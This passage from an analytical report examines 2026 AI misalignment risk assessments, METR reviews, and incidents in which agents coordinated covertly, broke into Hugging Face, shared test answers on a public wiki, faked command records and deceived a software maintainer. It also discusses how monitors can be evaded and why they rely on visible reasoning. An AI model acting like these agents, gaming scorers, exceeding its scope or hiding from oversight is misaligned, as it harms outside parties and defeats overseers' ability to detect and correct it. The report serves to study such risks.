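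Mowshowitz doubts that the company would have noticed a problem, because AI systems had unintended internet access in about 141,000 of its own test runs, and Anthropic discovered this only through a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found in them another break-in to a real outside system, carried out by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic had therefore published its "very low" ratings in February without knowing about the incident. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no further cases of similar severity.

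Mowshowitz has two further objections to the ratings:

- Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that it would prevent the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. But if misalignment is everywhere and nobody has found it, the safeguards have already failed at their first job.
- The formal model treats context-dependent misalignment as a narrower problem than the pervasive kind. But the relevant context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a great deal to gain, and those are the worst times for it to misbehave.

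Both objections seem right to methodologically cautious readers because a test can only rule out behaviour that would appear in it.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its overall misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. It had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic did not publish its assessment of that test, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), until October.

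Mowshowitz noticed that the overall risk couldn't consistently be rated "very low", because Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low" and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. This assumes that the ratings mean the same thing throughout, which is hard to check because they have no strict definition. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk "medium".

The new rating therefore reflects a loss of confidence more than a measured increase in danger. Like METR's conclusion about the four companies, it has no number attached. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticises companies more generally for not making structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify or refute. The August report is better than most in this respect, since critics can at least challenge one factor at a time.

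### METR agrees, for a different reason

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

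Jurkovic and colleagues accept the low risk rating but reject much of the support for it, as METR did with the R&D section in May. Their review is therefore not an endorsement of Anthropic's argument. Reporting only that an independent evaluator confirmed the low risk would be accurate, but it would leave out the most useful part of the review, its criticism of that argument.

In November METR reviewed the R&D section of the August report, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. (Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration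 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when overall AI capabilities progress twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic is most concerned about a far more extreme danger, in which AI research speeds itself up until a single year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. A company could therefore cross the threshold while the risk of catastrophe was still low, so METR's two findings are consistent.

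The warning still has a practical purpose. Anthropic planned to complete several protective measures by the time its models reached the threshold, including central logs of all critical AI development work, with AI systems checking them for problems. If the models crossed the threshold by July and nobody at the company recognised it, those measures would be late.

The measurements available in July left room for doubt. According to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based R&D tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to be informative. A newer test, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of real problems from Anthropic's past work. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score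 about 85%. But a model can greatly speed up research without replacing the staff, so a score well below 85% is weak evidence of whether progress has doubled.

### Why the reason for "low" matters

Suppose two companies are both rated "low" risk. At the first, the agents aren't yet capable enough to do serious harm. At the second, they are, but the company would reliably catch and stop them. The ratings will probably diverge within months, because both companies are working as hard as they can to make their agents more capable. The first company could lose its low rating even if nobody there makes a mistake.

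An argument from limited capability also depends on establishing where the limits are, which is getting harder. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities, but couldn't find one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier R&D projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The main support for METR's October judgement is thus weakening, and it is getting harder to tell how much of it remains.

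An argument based on safeguards does not necessarily weaken in the same way. If two people must approve any access to a model's weights, an agent gains little from being better at programming, though it might gain something from being better at lying. Greater skill could help more against monitoring. METR reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

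Current models have to write out their plans as visible reasoning, which is why METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. Monitoring, one of the main safeguards, therefore works largely because of a limit on what models can do. If models learn to plan without writing the plan down, the capability argument and the monitoring argument will fail together. An assessor should therefore ask whether each safeguard would still work against an agent that could plan without leaving a written record.

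### Hazards that need no scheming agent

Anthropic's formal model covers harm from misaligned computations. It excludes harm from honest mistakes, such as when a well-meaning AI agent and a tired engineer together break something important. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have long studied accidents like this, where every part does roughly what it should but the combination is still dangerous.

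Carlucci and colleagues applied their three methods to the internal use of AI coding agents. They define loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. They pieced together a generic company from public documents, gave it a reasonable set of safeguards, and looked for what could still go wrong.

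Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a design for missing parts before anyone builds it. Carlucci and colleagues treated the companies' published frameworks as the design and found about 50 points that were incomplete or inconsistent. No one is publicly named as responsible for keeping access policies up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a system, or reporting incidents. Someone has the authority to expand a deployment, but no one is named as having the authority to shrink it. Companies may well have filled these roles internally, but outsiders can't check.

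In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst lists the actions meant to keep a system safe and works out when each could fail to do so. For example, an attempt to stop an agent can come too late even if no component has broken. The monitor may flag the right behaviour and the staff may make the right decision, but the agent can do the damage while the alert waits in a queue or the decision goes through several approvals.

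The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with ordinary variation in how people and systems do their work. It produced four patterns:

- Controls can drift together. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures and all reduce the margin of safety.
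- A new model can arrive overnight, while the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one.
- Agents write more and more of the code, tests and documentation that people later use to decide what is normal. An agent's systematic errors can end up in the very tests that should catch them.
- A reviewer sees the agent's explanation alongside its code, and tends to check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

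None of these requires an agent with bad intentions, so a test for scheming would not detect them. They still affect Anthropic's formal model, because if monitoring and review weaken together, safeguards fail to prevent a larger fraction of the harm from every kind of misalignment.

Some of this may already be out of date, because Carlucci and colleagues assumed that people ordinarily review agents' code before it is merged. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that a Claude model now does most of Anthropic's internal code reviews instead of people. If so, agents would persuade human reviewers less often, but the problem of agents setting their own standards would be worse.

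The systems approach also has limits. Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, so they don't know whether any of the four patterns occurs in practice. They give no probabilities and don't rank the hazards. They think numerical estimates aren't yet possible because there is no accepted way to break loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of what models are inclined to do. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it is unsuited to analyzing an agent that deliberately works against the controls. Assessing such an agent still requires the kind of argument Anthropic makes.

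But the systems approach does identify things a company could measure every month: how long it takes to act on an alert, what share of agent activity the monitors cover, how many exceptions to the rules exist and how old they are, and how much agent-written code there is per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing these figures in aggregate and giving an auditor the full data in confidence. An assessor could then check whether safeguards that supported a "low" rating in July were still working in December.

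## What do real incidents show about the risk?

METR concluded in May 2026 that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't hide a large one from a company that was actively looking. Three incidents that came to light over the following months are a rough test of that judgement. Two involved OpenAI's agents, and the third happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. All three seem to have arisen from training or testing, so they are better evidence about agents inside developers and test laboratories than about the products customers use.

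### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent gets a piece of software with a specified flaw and must exploit it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages through an internal service for installing software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

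Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to go public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, and attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. That was quick relative to the attack, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, as early as late May. OpenAI's public disclosure came about eight weeks after those first observations.

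The incident raised estimates of what agents can do together. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. But the agents' judgement was poor. They had worked out early on how to generate the flag for any task, but concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and they could have got full marks by submitting the flag.

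The evidence on motive is more unsettling. OpenAI (2026) initially reported that the agents broke in to get test solutions. METR's investigators later had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. Knowing how to fool the scorer would help with every task, while a stolen solution helps with only one. Some agents also collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. METR's earlier finding that agents overreached to finish tasks, not to gain lasting power, still seems broadly right, but the distinction is less clear when agents seek general-purpose access for other agents that will outlast them.

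A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent actually alerted one.

OpenAI did worst on opportunity. It monitored the visible reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but not of the agents in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that its normal ChatGPT set-up can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. The first claim may make the monitoring look slightly better than it is, because OpenAI had already improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

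The strongest challenge to METR's May conclusion came on 4 July, before the attack, when the agents' traffic crashed the software service and OpenAI opened a security investigation. OpenAI blocked one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase their messages. The leaders of that response didn't realise that agents had been talking to one another, so the evaluations resumed, and within a day the agents had a new way to communicate. Strictly speaking, the May conclusion still holds, because OpenAI had launched these agents itself and METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people. But "active investigation" now looks like a demanding condition, since OpenAI investigated and fixed a real fault without noticing that a thousand agents were working together.

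METR's account also has limits. Two METR employees and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own research computers, which continued until 19 July. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators noticed no lies, but they weren't confident they would have noticed any.

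### The wiki

DseWiki is an old and largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit. tbreak (2026) dates the agents' first successful edit to 24 May. Activity grew in June as agents shared test answers and ways around restrictions. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that when moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

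The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, documented this incident, and Reuters reported it on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards, more than three months after the first edit. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI said it considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

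The wiki matters most as evidence of motive, because it was a second place, this time a public one, where agents had gathered to help one another cheat. METR's July investigation did not examine whether the break-in belonged to a broader pattern, and the wiki makes it harder to attribute the message board to one odd model on one badly designed test. The wiki also showed that agents have opportunities well beyond a company's own computers. Any neglected website that accepts text can serve as a meeting point, and its owner has no reason to watch for AI agents. The wiki adds little evidence about means, since editing an open wiki takes no great skill.

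### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI was the fastest to disclose its own failure. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut the tests down within about an hour. The press had reported the incident by 6 August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

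In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

This gave a different picture of agents' motives from the Hugging Face attack. In that attack, agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and when one proposed emailing a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. At AISI, an agent deceived people directly without being prompted to. A mistake in some prompts was partly responsible, because it led the agent to think it couldn't succeed within the rules. But AISI also saw such behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to succeed legitimately.

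AISI created most of the opportunity by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against hacking, and not monitoring the test live. Nobody has found resulting harm, but AISI says that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that this depended on a person being alert. The failed persuasion fits METR's earlier view that agents are weak at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. It would be unwise to rely on that weakness for long, because this is a single case that depended on one maintainer's good judgement.

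### Scoring overreach and deception

To compare such varied events, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the catalogue behind the Frontier Risk Report, scores each one on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active human investigation or an effort to shut it down. Within each tier, a Claude model assigns a finer score, rating overreach by how hard the same actions would have been for a human and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

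Of the 44 incidents in the catalogue, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every one.

The July break-in fits less well, because agents were now corrupting the records that a human investigator would use. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained faked records in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes were small and fairly obvious tests, and METR found no sign that agents managed to rewrite their past records.

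Some people object to language that implies AI systems have plans of their own. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the models "went rogue", which suggests a rebellion, whereas AISI itself called the behaviour "unsanctioned". Cotra (2026), one of the investigators of the July attack, wrote about it in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A commenter on that essay suggested a simpler description, in which the system tries very hard to complete its task, and communicating or hiding information turns out to be useful for that.

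OpenAI's findings support the commenter to a fair degree. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messaging came from training agents to work in teams. On this account, the agents were doing what their training had rewarded, but in the wrong setting.

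METR's scale avoids part of the objection because its tiers concern what it would take to catch or stop an agent, which an evaluator can judge without any view about machine minds. The word "knowingly" is still a difficulty, because the overreach scale depends on it.

In a modest sense of the word, an agent "knowingly" oversteps if its reasoning states a limit and it then crosses that limit anyway. This is often easy to check in the July transcripts. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", observed that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and carried on. The distinction matters without any claim about consciousness, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction may behave better if the instruction is clearer, but one that restates it correctly and then ignores it probably won't. Dropping "knowingly" would give both agents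 the same score, although they need quite different remedies.

The modest meaning applies only where the agent's reasoning is available and clear. METR says that many public reports contain too little information for easy grading. AISI had full access to its own runs but still can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world rather than in a fictional test. Using an AI grader adds another problem, because the grader may adopt the agent's viewpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol often did this when reading transcripts during the July investigation, and in one case it did not state explicitly that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. So the deception scores, which rest mainly on what an agent did, deserve somewhat more trust than the overreach scores, though neither can be used to assign blame.

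### Why counting incidents misleads

Incident totals can't be meaningfully compared across companies or years, as the sources of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue show. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where staff had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones that looked most interesting on a quick review. Two came from companies that asked to remain anonymous. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards.

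The seven-eighths figure for Anthropic's models mostly reflects which company publishes detailed accounts of its models' misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that they cause seven-eighths of the trouble. If one company has 100 incidents in a year and detects and publishes half of them, while another has 400 and detects and publishes 5%, the public sees 50 incidents from the first and 20 from the second. The first looks two and a half times worse, although it had a quarter as many incidents.

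Detection varies over time as well as between companies. Days after the wiki story, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had found at least a dozen more sites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had acted without authorisation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding others. A chart of reported incidents would show a jump in September because more people were searching.

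It isn't even clear what to count. AISI's case could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits to the wiki, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, and an agent may use several names. Databases can't solve these problems, because they contain only what people happened to notice and report. They can also be wrong. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, dates the wiki episode to spring 2024, two years too early.

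Disclosure was largely voluntary, since no US law required OpenAI to report these incidents, though the EU's AI Act may have. Most reports also omit the number of runs. AISI's small test is more informative than many longer lists of incidents because it includes that number. Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, under the same unusually permissive conditions.

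### What a clean record can rule out

The five other models in AISI's test had no such incident in their 44 runs. The rule of three estimates how high the risk could still be. If an event has not happened in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its chance of happening in any one run is about 3/n.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the chance of an event per run is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Taking logarithms gives pn ≈ 3.0, so p ≈ 3/n.

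Pooling the 44 runs across all five models gives a bound of about 7% per run. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine, and the bound for a single model would be nearly 30%, so a clean record would rule out only rates higher than that.

Even a much longer record without an event would not rule out many events at scale. If 10,000 independent runs produce no event, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a company that starts a million runs should expect 300 events. The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the evidence, not a best guess, and the true rate could be zero. Lowering the bound to one event per million runs would take about three million runs without an event.

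The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every event. If monitors catch only a tenth of them, 10,000 runs with no detected events provide about as much evidence as 1,000 runs with perfect detection, and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. OpenAI didn't run its reasoning monitors on the July evaluations, so a lack of alerts from them would have been very weak evidence that nothing had happened.

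### Why agents' runs are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each run is independent of the others. Agents' runs violate this assumption in several ways, and the July incident involved most of them.

Copies of one model have the same weights, so whatever leads one copy to cheat will tend to lead the others to cheat in the same situation. They also often face the same situation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents also shared infrastructure, so all of them could exploit a weakness that one discovered.

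The agents on the board talked to one another. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of them were taking part in the Hugging Face attack. After one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation rose to over 90%. An evaluator who had sampled the agents on 9 July would have found none breaking into Hugging Face, and might have concluded that any given agent had at most a small chance of doing so.

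Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 agents in ten batches of 1,000, and the agents within each batch influence one another so strongly that either many misbehave or none do. If all ten batches are clean, the evaluator has ten independent observations rather than 10,000. The 95% upper bound on the chance that many agents misbehave in the next batch is then about 26%. Real runs probably fall between this case and full independence, but nobody knows where. How strongly the agents influence one another may also change from week to week, depending on whether they have found a way to communicate.

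Dependence also affects how the 300 events in a million runs would be distributed. They might involve 300 agents acting alone on different days, each of which a monitor could catch separately, or 300 agents acting together on one afternoon. The average rate is the same, but the second case is far more dangerous, and a safeguard designed for single agents may not work against it.

### From near misses to catastrophe

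A near miss is an event that could have led to an accident but didn't, because something stopped it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems for recording near misses along with accidents, and that investigators use the records to find root causes and patterns. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so a field can learn from them before a disaster happens.

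One can write the rate of catastrophes as the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about the first factor but almost none about the second, because no catastrophe has occurred. If one treats the three incidents as independent near misses, the exact version of the calculation above gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the chance that the next one becomes a catastrophe. Nobody thinks the chance is close to that high, but that judgment rests on knowledge of what agents can do and the obstacles they face, not on the count of incidents. Aviation researchers can estimate the equivalent chance better because they have extensive records of both near misses and accidents.

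If the maintainer had approved the malicious code, AISI would have had to deal with a supply-chain attack. If the July agents had continued unnoticed, OpenAI might have had a large rogue deployment on its research computers, where the agents had already gained full administrator access to one cluster. Both outcomes would have been serious, but not catastrophes on the scale that worries people most. The agents were trying to get a score, and there is no evidence that they would have resisted being switched off once they had it.

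Cotra, who stresses that this is a personal view, takes the July attack more seriously than that. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure has no agreed scale behind it and mainly conveys how surprised a well-informed investigator was. Cotra argues that in half a year, publicly known misbehaviour went from single agents editing a test to over a thousand agents cooperating on projects that outlasted any one of them. Another jump of that size in scale, ambition and deceptiveness might motivate agents to maintain a hidden deployment inside the company. That deployment could draw in each new model and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Cotra expects agents to be capable of establishing one within about six months.

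The main question is whether another such jump is likely, and three incidents can't answer it. Both organisations have since changed the conditions under which the incidents happened. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluation in which models of this capability use tools, and AISI is restricting internet access. Those changes should make a repeat less likely, but the agents keep improving, which makes any given gap in the safeguards more dangerous.

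The incidents are more useful for identifying which barriers held. At AISI, the barrier was a person who distrusted a stranger's code. At Hugging Face, it was partly the company's security team, which cut off access on 13 July. But most of the agents involved, including all the main coordinators, had already stopped early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was or why it ended them then.

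## What do tests of AI models show about the risk?

Evaluators can run the same test on every company's models, under the same conditions and with a known number of attempts, which nobody can do with an incident. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure how it tends to behave. Until recently, capability tests provided most of the reassurance because models kept failing them.

### The argument from inability

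If a model fails at tasks that are easier than causing some harm, even after evaluators have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably couldn't cause the harm either. An example from the four-company exercise is the test in which Anthropic's models could barely tell good strategies for evading monitors from bad ones.

The argument has four premises:

1. Any agent able to cause the harm could also do the test tasks.
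2. The model fails the test tasks.
3. The evaluators gave it the tools, instructions and time it needed to do its best.
4. The model was trying to succeed.

If one of these is false, the harm may still be unlikely, but the test is no longer a reason to think so.

Getting a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, takes considerable work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR does it. METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and passes results back to it) and fixes any failures the set-up causes. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks whether the agent had enough room to finish. This usually takes at least one or two weeks. An evaluator who rushes could easily mistake a bad set-up for a weak model. Six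 runs are also few for any single task. An agent that fails all six could still have as much as a 39% chance of success per attempt, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. Failure across many related tasks is much better evidence that an agent lacks an ability.

A model might also fail a test on purpose (sandbagging). Evaluators can look for signs of this in its visible reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5, but only while models write their plans down. Evaluators can also look for odd results, such as a model solving a hard problem but failing an easier one of the same kind.

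The test tasks may lack something that would make the harm easier to cause in practice. METR's standard runs are independent of one another, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked together. An evaluator might have correctly found that none of those agents could carry out the attack alone, and still failed to predict that they could do it together.

The argument that a model can't cause a particular harm because it fails a test no longer works once models pass that test. A model that passes may still be unable to cause the harm, but evaluators then need a harder test to show it.

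Cheating by AI agents makes test results harder to interpret. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and found agents using leaked solutions and gaming the graders. If evaluators count such runs as successes, they overestimate the model's capability, but if they count them as failures, they may underestimate it, because the agent might have solved the task without cheating.

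### Measuring difficulty by human time

To apply the argument, evaluators need a way to rank tasks by difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) proposed using the time a task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

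For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an agent with a horizon of four hours and s = 1. It would succeed on about 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

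METR found that an agent's attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 20% success rate on 16-hour tasks therefore shouldn't be treated as a separate chance on each attempt, which would give an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A low success rate on long tasks may instead mean that an agent can already do some of them reliably, and an assessor would want to know whether these include the dangerous ones.

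The estimates also depend on how well METR knows how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the argument from inability depends on the current length of the horizons rather than their growth rate, because it has to show what an agent can't do now.

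The same proportional increase in human time can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks barely got harder for AI as the human time rose from about two minutes to 30. Extending an AI system's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

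### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a capability update on public models by Kinniment and colleagues. METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, and others that were more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

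That is quick even to people who work on this. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a forecast from January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours, or one working week.

The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

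These results fit METR's view in May that agents were good at work with quick feedback and poor at strategy. They also give some indirect support to the reassuring half of METR's conclusion, that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. But an evaluation that METR's own researchers would want to use is a high standard, and an agent could fall well short of it and still hide a few processes from a busy engineer.

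METR's title for the update says that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Its earlier work shows several reasons why:

- **Long tasks are scarce and poorly timed.** Cotra explains that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that it has more often had to guess how long they take people. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.
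- **Models have reached the top of the scale.** From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.
- **Open-ended work has no automatic score.** A program either passes its checks or it doesn't, but somebody at METR had to read every evaluation that the models designed.
- **Evaluators have to look for cheating.** At METR, several people review each suspicious run before deciding how to score it.

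Agents at the top of the scale are hard to tell apart. Suppose two agents with horizons of 60 and 300 hours each attempt 20 tasks that take a person ten hours. With s = 1 again, the weaker agent should solve about 17 and the stronger about 19. A few badly built tasks could hide this fivefold difference in horizon.

The measurements also have gaps. METR's time-horizon page, last updated in May, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. An industry-wide judgement based on it would omit some companies' best public models and whatever they were using internally.

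Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that a week on METR's tasks corresponds to far less than a week of real work. Naam compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with METR-style time horizons estimated from a general index of AI capabilities. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect because it converts one measure into another, but METR agrees about the direction of the gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it compares agents with someone new to a project instead of a colleague who knows it well.

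If benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in messy real conditions, agents are less dangerous than their scores suggest, so the error is fairly harmless for an assessor who wants to rule out a risk. But some of what a rogue agent needs to do isn't messy. Setting up machines and running copies of itself is much like METR's test tasks, so a long time horizon on those tasks should count as strong evidence that agents can start a rogue deployment, though weaker evidence that they can keep one hidden.

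### How often agents cheat

As models pass more capability tests, the case for low risk has to rest more on how they behave. METR put little weight on behavioural benchmarks in its first assessment, partly because their scenarios are so artificial. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that partly avoids this objection, because one of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

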